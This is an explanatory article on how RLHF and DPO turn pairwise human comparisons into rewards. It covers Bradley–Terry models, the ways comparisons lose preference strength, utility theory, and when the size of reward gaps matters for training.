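# Preference strength and fallback choices in human feedback for training AI

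## How comparisons between responses become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI language models on people's judgments of the models' responses. Most of these judgments are comparisons, in which an annotator (a person who judges model responses for training data) reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Developers use comparisons where no answer key exists, as with tone or the quality of a poem. People can often recognise the better of two answers even when they couldn't write it themselves.

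In *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject, Lambert gives the example of two chatbots that each wrote a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. If an annotator picks the first poem, the dataset gains one triple made up of the prompt, the chosen response, and the rejected response.

The triple records which poem the annotator chose, but not the preference strength, meaning how much better they found it, so a very slight preference and a strong one produce identical entries. It also omits the fallback choice, the option the annotator would take if the chosen poem were unavailable. The other poem came second out of two, which doesn't show how it would compare with a third. Acceptability is lost too, since an annotator who disliked both poems still had to choose one. Some interfaces offer buttons such as "slightly better" or "about the same", but according to Lambert, almost everyone reduces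 the answers to chosen and rejected before training.

### The training pipeline

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard pipeline in three phases. Developers first take a model that has learned to predict text and fine-tune it on examples of good answers. This produces the starting model, which the literature calls the reference policy. A policy is a language model seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability.

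In the second phase, researchers feed prompts to the starting model, sample two responses to each, and show the pairs to annotators, who choose the one they prefer. The researchers then use these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each response to a prompt a numerical score. The reward model is often a copy of the starting model with a new final layer that outputs the score. Training adjusts it until chosen responses tend to score higher than rejected ones.

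The third phase needs no annotators. The language model writes fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of whatever scored well. The quantity to maximise, averaged over prompts, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a response, $r$ the score, $\pi$ the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model. The second term penalizes the policy for drifting from the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the policy's probabilities differ from the starting model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for responses like the ones annotators compared, and without a penalty the policy can end up producing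 only a few high-scoring responses.

In theory, this problem has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best policy multiplies every response's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. The odds of one response against another change by a factor of $\exp(\text{gap}/\beta)$, where the reward gap is the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. At $\beta = 1$, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7 and a gap of 3 multiplies them by 20. At $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 1 multiplies them by about 22,000. The size of the gap therefore affects training, even though no annotator supplied a size. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, for this reason, errors that look minor in the reward model can grow at this stage.

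Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model by rearranging the exact solution to express the reward in terms of the policy. If a policy is the best one for some reward, that reward must equal $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so developers can put the log-ratios straight into the comparison loss and train the language model on the triples as if it were a classifier. DPO uses the same triples and the same assumption about how people choose, so it also lacks any information that the triples leave out.

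### The Bradley–Terry model

That assumption is the Bradley–Terry model. It makes the chance of preferring response A to response B depend only on their reward gap:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic curve. A gap of 0 means even chances. A gap of 1 means that A wins 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means 95%. To fit the scores, developers minimise the average over all triples of

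$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,\text{chosen}) - r(x,\text{rejected})\big)$$

If the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one, the loss on that triple is 0.31, and if the gap is 3 points, the loss is 0.05. If the model scores the chosen response 1 point below the rejected one, the loss is 1.31, so training adjusts the model mostly in response to pairs it orders wrongly.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula in 1952 as a method for analysing paired comparisons, and one of its traditional uses is ranking sports teams. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, brought it to deep reinforcement learning, using essentially the same loss as the one above. They asked contractors to compare one- to two-second video clips of Atari games and simulated robots, and taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with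 about an hour of human time. People could also mark two clips as equally good, which counted as half a win for each, or say that they could not compare them, which excluded the pair from the data. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace the later move to text, from choices among four completions in 2019 to pairs of summaries and then general chat.

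Only gaps within a prompt enter that loss. Take two responses with scores 2 and 1, and add 100 to both. The gap between 102 and 101 is still 1, the win probability is still 73%, and the loss has not moved. The same holds for any constant $c(x)$, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt:

$$\big(r(x,A) + c(x)\big) - \big(r(x,B) + c(x)\big) = r(x,A) - r(x,B)$$

Zhao (2026) concludes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary for each prompt. Policy training does not determine it either. Adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt multiplies all their weights by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are rescaled into probabilities, so Rafailov and colleagues show that the best policy stays the same. In practice, a single network scores all prompts, and its scores imply a zero point for each one, but the comparisons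 did not determine that point. A score of 5 on one prompt and 2 on another is therefore no evidence that the first response is better. Two excellent answers can get the same pair of scores as two terrible ones, so scores fitted this way cannot measure whether a response is acceptable.

### Strength from win frequencies

Gaps look like a different matter, because the formula also works in reverse. If A wins a share $p$ of its comparisons with B, then

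$$\text{gap} = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose 100 annotators judge the same pair of responses. If 73 choose A, the reward gap is 0.99, and if 95 choose A, it is 2.94. The second preference appears to be about three times as strong as the first, although no annotator said how strongly they felt.

The sizes of the gaps depend on an assumption about noise in annotators' choices. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) assume that each response has a fixed true value, that each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and that the difference between the biases follows a standard logistic distribution. The biases then rarely overturn a large advantage, so frequent wins indicate large advantages. If the difference between the biases follows a standard normal distribution instead, win rates of 73% and 95% correspond to gaps of 0.6 and 1.7, a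 ratio of 2.7. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Under that assumption, no response can win more than 95% of the time, so a 95% win rate implies an infinite gap, whereas the plain formula gives about 3.

The amount of noise matters as much as its shape. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), an audit of Nvidia's HelpSteer3 comparisons, concedes that such data cannot separate a larger reward gap from a larger gap relative to the noise, because both the true gap and the noise on each prompt are out of sight. The extreme case is easy to construct. Give 100 people two versions of an answer that differ by one typo, and all 100 may choose the clean version while hardly caring. The formula returns an infinite gap. (The 73 may also be 73 people who disagree with the other 27, and combining people raises questions of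 its own.)

The formula also requires preferences to be consistent, because the gaps between scores add up. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. If annotators prefer A to C only 60% of the time, no set of scores fits all three rates. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that minimising the loss recovers the true win probabilities whenever some set of scores can represent them, and otherwise gives the closest fit the formula allows. With the three pairs equally common, the closest fit predicts 61%, 61% and 72%. The comparisons with C have reduced the gap between A and B from 1 to less than 0.5.

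### One judgment per pair

The discussion so far has assumed that win frequencies are known, but in RLHF they usually aren't. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between the answers of competing models. There, 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, each response is compared only once, with one other response, so $N$ responses yield $N/2$ comparisons. Estimating $N$ separate scores takes at least on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons. For 10,000 responses, the dataset would contain 5,000 comparisons, while estimating the scores would take roughly 90,000.

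A single judgment gives a win frequency of either 100% or 0%, and the reverse formula turns either one into an infinite gap. The loss for a single pair has the same problem, because it keeps falling as the gap grows and never reaches a minimum.

When the scores stay finite, it is because a single network produces them all from the text, rather than estimating each one separately, and gives similar texts similar scores. If answers that cite a source beat answers that don't in 73% of a thousand different pairs, the network can learn a gap of about 1 for citing a source, even though no pair appeared twice. Sun and colleagues prove a version of this for a network that scores numerical summaries of the text. Under smoothness assumptions about the true reward, the network's predicted win probabilities approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate.

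This addresses the sparsity problem, but it changes what the reward gap measures. The gap now reflects how consistently a kind of difference decides annotators' choices across many pairs. How strongly an annotator feels about a particular pair matters only to the extent that it tracks this consistency. If annotators almost always reject the response with a typo but notice a wrong drug dose only 73% of the time, the typo produces the larger gap.

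A flexible network can also fit annotators' individual choices instead of the pattern across them. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) lists fitted probabilities converging to 1 as a common failure of Bradley–Terry reward models. By then, the size of the gap between two responses' rewards probably depends more on how long training ran than on anything the annotators did. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same diagnosis, that choice probabilities carry some information about preference strength, but strength is hard to infer from choices alone when each comparison appears only once. It tries to recover strength from other signals.

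The obvious remedy is to have several people judge each pair and keep all their answers. Such data are scarce, according to *Whose Gold?* (2026). In PRISM, a dataset of conversations between people and language models, each conversation belongs to one participant, so no two people rate the same item. Halpern and colleagues report that when developers collect several votes, many prominent systems keep only the majority's choice and treat the other votes as noise. A 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote for the same response then produce the same triple.

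People do not always make the same choice when they repeat a comparison. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their own comparisons after three days, with their earlier choices hidden, and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 cases. The sample is small, and the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower, but that is still well below 100%. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' answers range from stable preferences, through weak ones that depend on how the task poses the question, to answers that reflect no preference. The training data counts each of these answers as one full win.

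## What "strength of preference" can mean

Researchers who try to recover preference strength use the term for at least five different quantities. These quantities are easy to confuse because they often rise and fall together, but any of them can be large while another is small.

### Five quantities under one name

Utility is a number that stands for how good an outcome is for a person. Kaufmann and colleagues define the strength of a person's preference for A over B as the difference in utility, $u(A) - u(B)$. Nobody can observe utility directly, so this definition also needs a measurement procedure.

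Consistency is how reliably a person makes the same choice when a comparison is repeated. If someone picks A over B with probability $q$ each time, two of their choices match with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. The ten participants matched their own earlier choices 68% of the time, which would mean they picked their favourite 80% of the time if all the pairs were alike. Low consistency does not always mean a small difference in utility, because the options may be hard to compare. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) gives the example of health insurance plans that differ in monthly cost, provider network and covered services. A person may waver between two such plans even if one is much better for them.

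Confidence is the probability a person gives to their chosen option being the better one. For example, a person might ask whether they can take two medicines together. One answer says yes, and the other says to check with a pharmacist first. The person thinks there is a 90% chance that checking would waste their time, losing them 1 unit of utility, and a 10% chance that it would prevent a harm of 100 units. The expected gain from the cautious answer is $0.1 \times 100 - 0.9 \times 1 = 9.1$ units. They would choose it every time, even though they think it will probably turn out to be the worse answer.

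*Measuring Choice Difficulty* (Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. It compares how random a person's choices are, how confident the person is, and how much utility the person can expect from choosing. One situation can rank above another on any two of these measures and below it on the third. Expected utility depends on how much is at stake in each case, whereas randomness and confidence depend only on which option is better.

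Agreement is the share of people who choose the same option. A group may split 50–50 between a steakhouse and a vegetarian restaurant even though nobody is close to indifferent. As Si points out, a 60% share for one option could mean that everybody picks it 60% of the time, or that 60% of people always pick it and the rest never do.

Mixing people with different tastes can also produce win rates that make no sense as one person's preferences. In a snack experiment that Si reanalyses, participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. Given the first two figures, the Bradley–Terry model would predict 88% for the last one. Yet four groups of people who never waver reproduce all three:

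| Share of people | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks |
| 23% | Fruit snacks, KitKat, M&M's |
| 16% | Fruit snacks, M&M's, KitKat |
| 3% | KitKat, fruit snacks, M&M's |

In this population, nobody has the mild preference for KitKat over fruit snacks that a 61% win rate suggests.

Single anonymous choices cannot distinguish disagreement between annotators from inconsistency within each annotator. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that a 50–50 split fits a population that answers at random, one with two fixed and opposing camps, and one in which nobody has a preference but the interface demands an answer. Asking the same annotators twice reveals whether there are fixed camps. If there are, two different annotators disagree half the time, but each annotator gives the same answer both times. This method assumes that people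 answer afresh the second time and don't just repeat an answer they remember. Distinguishing random answers from absent preferences also requires a "no preference" option.

Importance is a property of the question, and it can differ from how strongly a person prefers one answer over another. Someone asking about a drug dose may care a great deal about the subject but be almost indifferent between two correct answers with different wording. Someone asking for a limerick may find one attempt wonderful and another dreadful, even though the request matters little to them. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) separates preferences among responses to one prompt from preferences among whole models, whose answers differ on many prompts. If each prompt has its own utility scale, comparing models also requires a weight for each prompt, and importance is that weight. If a single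 scale covers every prompt, the utility differences already include importance.

### Utility from choices between lotteries

A ranking alone does not determine utility differences. If someone ranks A over B over C, the utilities 3, 2 and 1 fit that ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1. *Choice-based cardinal utility* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2016) describes how many early twentieth-century economists came to hold that choices reveal only an order. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, derived more than an order from choices by adding chance to the options.

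Their theorem concerns a person who can rank every lottery over a set of outcomes. The ranking must be transitive and continuous (with no sudden jumps as the odds change), and mixing two lotteries with the same third one must not reverse their order. There is then a utility function $u$ such that the person weakly prefers lottery $P$ to lottery $Q$ exactly when its expected utility is at least as high:

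$$P \succsim Q \iff \mathbb{E}_P[u] \ge \mathbb{E}_Q[u]$$

The zero and unit of this scale are arbitrary. The functions that represent the same choices in the same way as $u$ are exactly those of the form $\alpha u + \beta$ with $\alpha > 0$. Switching between them doesn't change the ratios between gaps, so it makes sense to say that one gap is three times another.

Suppose someone with a leaking tap could receive answer A, which fixes it, answer B, which fixes it with some extra trouble, or answer C, which is useless. Set $u(A) = 1$ and $u(C) = 0$. Now offer a choice between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability $p$ and C otherwise, and raise $p$ until the person is indifferent. If that happens at $p = 0.9$, then

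$$u(B) = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$$

The gap between A and B is 0.1 and the gap between B and C is 0.9, so the preference for B over C is nine times as strong as the preference for A over B. Another person with the same ranking might be indifferent at $p = 0.2$. Their preference for A over B would be four times as strong as their preference for B over C. Multiplying the first person's utilities by 10 and adding 50 gives 60, 59 and 50, and the ratio of the gaps is still nine.

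Lotteries with even chances can compare two gaps without finding any probability of indifference. Someone prefers a coin toss between $w$ and $z$ to a coin toss between $x$ and $y$ exactly when

$$\tfrac12 u(w) + \tfrac12 u(z) > \tfrac12 u(x) + \tfrac12 u(y) \iff u(w) - u(x) > u(y) - u(z)$$

If the person with the tap chooses a certain B over a coin toss between A and C, they must prefer B to C more strongly than they prefer A to B.

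Economists have argued since the 1940s about whether these gaps measure strength of preference. A person might find B halfway between C and A, but dislike gambling so much that they demand a 71% chance of A before giving B up. The lottery method then puts B at 0.71 and makes the lower gap 2.4 times the upper one, even though the person feels the two gaps are equal. Baccelli and Mongin add that the scale is unique only if preferences must be written as expected utilities, since the square or the exponential of expected utility can order the lotteries just as well. Lottery utility and a direct measure of preference differences need not coincide, and Bouyssou and Vansnick's *‘Cardinal Utility’ and Risky Choice* works out the conditions under which they do.

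The method also requires people to treat the stated odds as the real ones. According to Baccelli and Mongin, subjects in a 1957 experiment by Davidson, Suppes and Siegel seemed to prefer betting on one side of a fair coin to betting on the other. So the experimenters eventually used a die engraved with two nonsense syllables, ZEJ and ZOJ, and subjects seemed to have no preference between them.

Lotteries over answers to one prompt set a utility scale only for that prompt and that person. Measuring how much a prompt matters to someone would require lotteries that span several prompts, and comparing utility between people requires a further assumption.

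### Ordering the differences themselves

Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, start from judgments about four options at a time, of the form "the difference between $x$ and $y$ is no greater than the difference between $z$ and $w$". Their approach does not involve chance.

To show how choices could reveal such judgments, Suppes and Winet imagine giving someone a toaster and a floor waxer, then letting the person swap either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. If the person swaps the toaster, that swap is presumably worth at least as much to them as the other. An experimenter could also ask how much the person would pay for each swap. Suppes and Winet also accept introspection, and see "little reason to be ashamed of" it in fields such as welfare economics.

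They then list eleven axioms. The differences must form a complete and transitive order, adjacent differences must add up sensibly, and there must be a midpoint between any two options. If the axioms hold, there is a utility function $u$ such that

$$(x,y) \text{ differ no more than } (z,w) \iff |u(x)-u(y)| \le |u(z)-u(w)|$$

This utility scale is again unique except for its zero and unit. Midpoints turn an order into numbers. If A has utility 1 and C has utility 0, an answer equally distant from both has utility 0.5. The midpoint between that answer and A is at 0.75, and repeating the step towards A twice more gives 0.875 and 0.9375. If B is better than the answer at 0.875 and worse than the one at 0.9375, its utility lies between those numbers, and further midpoints narrow the range.

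Attitudes to risk no longer affect the measurement, but the method has other problems. No finite set of answers contains a midpoint for every pair, and Suppes and Winet concede that six appliances would not satisfy the axioms, though a larger set should come closer. Inferring preference strength from swaps also requires that owning one item does not change the value of another. Someone who keeps the waxer and gains the waffle iron has chosen that pair over the toaster and the blender. The inference fails if the items in a pair complement or replace each other.

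Ranking comparisons by strength is attractive for reward modelling because annotators would not have to produce any numbers. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, such a ranking is enough to identify utility up to a linear transformation.

### Whether win frequency measures strength

Bradley–Terry scores depend on another way of giving utility differences meaning, which is to read them from how often people choose. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, cite a definition that the economist Gérard Debreu gave in 1958:

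$$P(a \succ b) > P(c \succ d) \iff u(a)-u(b) > u(c)-u(d)$$

Whitfill and Slocum object with two pairs of answers. In the first pair, the answers differ only in an obvious spelling error. In the second, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. The better answer could win nearly 100% of the time in both pairs, and the Bradley–Terry model would then assign both the same reward gap. But the medical error matters far more, because it could put the reader in hospital, while the spelling error would only irritate them briefly.

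The best defence of frequency as a measure of strength is that choices are noisy, and noise overturns small differences more often than large ones. People asked which of two lines is longer make more mistakes when the lengths are close. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found the same pattern in choices between lotteries. In their first experiment, they estimated each participant's utility function from choices on 20 pairs of lotteries and used it to predict choices on another 37. Participants were less consistent when the estimated utilities of the two lotteries were closer. Testing on separate pairs matters because a model that assumes this relationship will tend to show it in the data used to fit the model.

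People may also vary their choices on purpose because they like to randomise, in which case frequency would partly measure a taste for randomness. But when Alós-Ferrer and colleagues offered participants an explicit way to randomise, the mixtures they chose did not match the proportions in their repeated choices. In a second experiment, halving all the prizes, which shrinks the utility differences, led participants to leave more decisions to a coin toss.

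This is good evidence that when one person chooses repeatedly among options of one kind, an option that wins more often has a larger advantage in utility. The evidence is stronger for the order of these differences than for their exact sizes, which still depend on the assumed shape of the noise. The inference also requires the comparisons to be about equally difficult. *Time will tell* (2018) describes a case where it can fail. If one option is at least as good as the other in every respect, people may choose it quickly and accurately even when the difference in utility is small. The answer with corrected spelling is an example. The insurance plans are the opposite case, where the difference is large but people choose inconsistently.

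Win rates sometimes show that difficulty varies. Si proves that differences in taste alone cannot explain A beating B 90% of the time, B beating C 90% of the time, and A beating C only 60% of the time. Differences in taste were enough to explain the odd win rates in the two datasets Si tested, on snacks and image similarity. Typical reward-modelling data mix many annotators, subjects and levels of difficulty, so frequency is probably a fair guide to strength only within narrow subsets, such as one annotator's repeated choices between summaries of similar articles.

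### Saturation near 0% and 100%

Even where frequency tracks strength, it measures strong preferences poorly. The Bradley–Terry formula turns a win rate $p$ into a gap between the two options' scores, and its slope, $\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$, grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. Near those extremes, a small error in the win rate produces a large error in the gap.

| Change in win rate | Change in inferred gap |
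|---|---|
| 50% to 51% | 0.04 |
| 90% to 91% | 0.12 |
| 98% to 99% | 0.70 |
| 99% to 99.9% | 2.31 |

With 100 annotators, one person's mistake can make the difference between 98% and 99%, which changes the gap as much as a rise from 50% to 67% would. If 99 people choose the corrected spelling and 98 choose the accurate medical advice, then under the formula, the spelling preference is stronger.

Errors of this kind spread to pairs that nobody has compared. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, study how a model's win rates for A against C and C against B determine its prediction for A against B. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds multiply:

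$$\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = \frac{P(A \succ C)}{P(C \succ A)} \times \frac{P(C \succ B)}{P(B \succ C)}$$

In their example, A beats C 99% of the time in the data and C beats B 2% of the time, which implies that A beats B 67% of the time. Two reward models then learn slightly different rates for A against C, 99.99% and 98.01%, each about one percentage point from the data. The formula now predicts that A beats B 99.5% of the time according to one model and 50% according to the other. (The paper prints 96% for the higher figure, but its own equation gives 99.5%.)

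The trouble arises because A and B are both far better than C. Which of them is better depends on the difference between two large gaps, and neither gap can be estimated precisely from the data. If C were much worse than A but much better than B, A would beat B almost every time under either model. The unstable case seems likely to come up in practice, whenever annotators compare good answers with terrible ones and the reward model has to work out which good answer is best. Replacing the logistic curve with another smooth one does not help, because any model of this general form can become arbitrarily sensitive, as Xu and Kankanhalli prove.

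Xu and Kankanhalli also tested the effect on a language model by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. In one arrangement, dogs beat birds in 99% of the samples, and no sample compared dogs with cats. They varied how often birds beat cats from 0% to 100% in five-point steps. Across the arrangements, fairly small changes in the training mix moved the model's preferences from near 0% to near 100%. Some of the jumps fell outside the regions where the theory predicts high sensitivity, and they suspect that the model's existing biases and difficulties in optimisation caused this.

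Rankings of three or more answers are less sensitive than pairs, according to Xu and Kankanhalli's analysis, but they cost more to collect. Developers can also weaken near-unanimous preferences before training, though this represents those preferences less faithfully. Xu and Kankanhalli suggest that weakening may suit general-purpose models, while keeping preferences at full strength may work better for a model that only has to suppress unsafe behaviour in a narrow domain.

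## When the order of preference is enough and when strength is needed

A sceptic could accept that comparisons leave out preference strength but argue that it doesn't matter. Suppose a model can give any response to a single prompt, and training makes it give the one with the highest reward. The model will then make the same choice under any reward that ranks the responses correctly, whether the best response is ahead by 0.1 or by 100.

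### When only the best response counts

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order. If the learned reward is a strictly increasing function of the true one, the same response maximises both. They compare reward models with neural classifiers, which people use for their accurate labels even though their predicted probabilities are often overconfident.

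Best-of-N sampling is a common procedure that needs only the order of the scores. The language model writes N responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Cubing every score would not change which response the user sees, because it preserves their order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly ordered reward is always optimal for this procedure. Even Kaufmann and colleagues, whose method is designed to learn preference strength, concede that in deterministic tasks the best policy depends only on order.

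Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, formalise the sceptic's position. They ask which measures of a model's quality depend on preference data alone, and they impose two conditions. With one prompt and one response per model, the measure must rise with the probability that people prefer the model's response to its rival's. With many prompts and responses, it must weight each by how often it occurs. Only a form of win rate meets both conditions, averaging some increasing function of the probability that the model's response beats a rival's. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and training can produce any policy, every such function leads to the same best policy, which always gives the response with the highest reward.

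This proof shows what preference data can support without further assumptions, but not that developers should care only about win rates. If prompts are weighted by frequency, a dangerous drug error counts no more than an equally common clumsy sentence.

### Uncertain outcomes

The order of preference is not enough when the outcome of a model's choice is uncertain. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of a system choosing between a risky action that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic and a safe action that is always mediocre.

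Say someone asks an AI agent to free up disk space. The agent could delete everything that looks like junk, which goes well 95% of the time but destroys the only copy of something important 5% of the time. Or it could move the files to a folder for the user to check, which always works but leaves the user with a chore. Let a clean deletion have a utility of 10 and the chore a utility of 8. Everyone ranks the three outcomes in the same order, but the best action depends on how bad it is to lose the file:

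| Utility of losing the file | Expected utility of deleting | Utility of moving | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 9.0 | 8 | Delete |
| −30 | 8.0 | 8 | Equal |
| −1,000 | −40.5 | 8 | Move |

Deleting is better only if the gap between the chore and the lost file is less than 19 times the gap between the clean deletion and the chore. The 19 comes from the 95-to-5 odds of success. A ranking of the outcomes cannot show how large one gap is relative to the other.

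Win rates can be misleading here because they don't reflect the value of a lost file. If annotators see one result of each action, deletion wins 95% of the comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a lead of 2.94 whether the lost file was a shopping list or a doctoral thesis.

The sceptic could reply that annotators should compare the actions before anyone knows the results. They would then be choosing between lotteries over results, and a complete order over lotteries does contain preference strength. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for agents that act over many steps, choices between lotteries over whole courses of action determine the utility of each course, except for the zero and unit of the scale. An order over the courses of action alone is not enough to find the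 best policy when the environment is random.

The reply works if annotators know the odds, but they usually don't. An annotator who reads the agent's plan to delete the files can't tell whether the risk of losing something important is 5% or 0.05%. The same problem arises in ordinary conversation. A model that writes a fasting plan without knowing whether the user has diabetes is also choosing a lottery, and the annotator may not know what share of users who ask for such a plan are diabetic.

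### Limited movement from the starting model

Standard RLHF doesn't simply train the model to give the top response, because the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues derive the best policy under this penalty by rewriting the training objective. For a single prompt,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

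where

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

and $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

Suppose the starting model gives response A 20% of the time and response B 80% of the time, and annotators prefer A. The table shows how often the best policy gives A:

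| Reward gap | $\beta = 5$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 40% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 31% | 83% | over 99.9% |

When the penalty is weak, the sceptic is right again, because the policy almost always gives A. At $\beta = 1$, the model usually gives the worse response if the gap is 1 and the better one if the gap is 3, even though the order of preference is the same.

Multiplying all the rewards and $\beta$ by the same number leaves the policy unchanged, so developers can tune $\beta$ to correct an error in the overall scale, but not to correct one gap that is too large relative to another. At $\beta = 1$, the gap of 3 moves the policy more than eight times as far from the starting model, in KL divergence, as the gap of 1 does. If both gaps occur in one training run, their sizes determine where the model changes most.

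Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, tested the effect of changing the gaps between rewards while keeping their order. In their example, one response beats a reference answer 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. At $\beta = 1$, Bradley–Terry rewards multiply the odds of the second response against the first by 10. If the reference answer was already good, a person might barely notice the difference between the two. Wang and colleagues therefore replace the reward with the logarithm of the probability of beating the reference answer, which keeps the order of the responses to each prompt but reduces the factor from 10 to 1.01.

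Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with each kind of reward, on data about helpfulness and harmlessness. For the same divergence from the starting model, the transformed reward produced higher win rates, as judged by other AI models. This is good evidence that the size of the gaps between rewards affects the result, but not that the new gaps match people's preference strength. They derived the new gaps from the assumption that a response only has to be good enough, without asking anyone how much better one response was than another.

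Some methods use only the order of preference to limit how far the model moves from its starting point. If the model writes four responses and a reward model picks the best, the chance of getting A rises from 20% to 59%, however large the gap in reward is. *InfAlign* (2024) replaces each reward with a score between 0 and 1 based on where the response ranks among the starting model's own responses, so stretching or squeezing the original rewards has no effect.

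These methods don't rely on badly measured gaps. But they replace preference strength with rarity, since a response gets a bigger boost if the starting model seldom writes anything as good. An answer that prevents a poisoning and an answer with slightly better rhythm get the same boost if they are equally rare.

The gaps between reward scores also affect how fast a model learns, which matters because developers often stop after a few passes through the prompts. Razin and colleagues took a reward that ordered every pair correctly and shrank the differences between its scores. A 2.8-billion-parameter language model improved more slowly on this reward than on others that scored its responses further apart but ordered only 59% to 66% of pairs of those responses correctly.

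However, this result is mostly about optimisation. In the first couple of passes, one inaccurate reward model worked better than the reward that Razin and colleagues defined as the truth. Wide gaps can speed up training whether or not they reflect what people want, and an inaccurate reward can eventually make the model worse.

### Trade-offs across prompts

A language model uses the same weights to answer every prompt, so a change that improves one answer can make another worse. In August 2025, Whitfill and Slocum published an impossibility theorem about such trade-offs. It assumes a developer whose preferences over whole models satisfy the axioms of expected utility. If the only data are binary comparisons between responses to the same prompt, no algorithm can always find the developer's favourite among the models that training can reach, however many comparisons it uses.

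The proof needs only two models and two prompts:

1. Training can reach model A and model B, and no others. A gives the better response to prompt 1, and B gives the better response to prompt 2. Their responses to all other prompts are the same.
2. Two developers agree about which response to each prompt is better, but they weight the prompts differently. Ana cares more about prompt 1 and prefers model A. Ben cares more about prompt 2 and prefers model B.
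3. The comparisons record only which response is better, so Ana and Ben produce identical datasets.
4. An algorithm that receives the same data and the same choice of models must return the same model to both of them.
5. If it returns A, it fails Ben, and if it returns B, it fails Ana.

The argument assumes that training can't produce a model that answers both prompts well. If it could, Ana and Ben would both want that model, and the order of their preferences would be enough. The fourth step also assumes that the algorithm doesn't choose at random. Tossing a coin would give each developer the right model only half the time. The proof doesn't depend on disagreement between annotators, because each dataset comes from one person's preferences.

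Whitfill and Slocum illustrate the problem with three prompts. Model A fixes a critical medical error in one answer, while model B improves the style of the other two, so B wins on two prompts. But if the medical fix is worth 100 and each style improvement is worth 0.2, A is better by 99.6. If the fix were worth only 0.1, B would be better by 0.3, and the comparisons would be the same.

The harm this does depends on how unequal the stakes are. The theorem allows any weighting of prompts, however unequal. In this example, the medical fix is worth 500 times as much as another improvement. If no improvement were worth more than 1.5 times any other, two would always outweigh one, and counting wins would pick the right model here.

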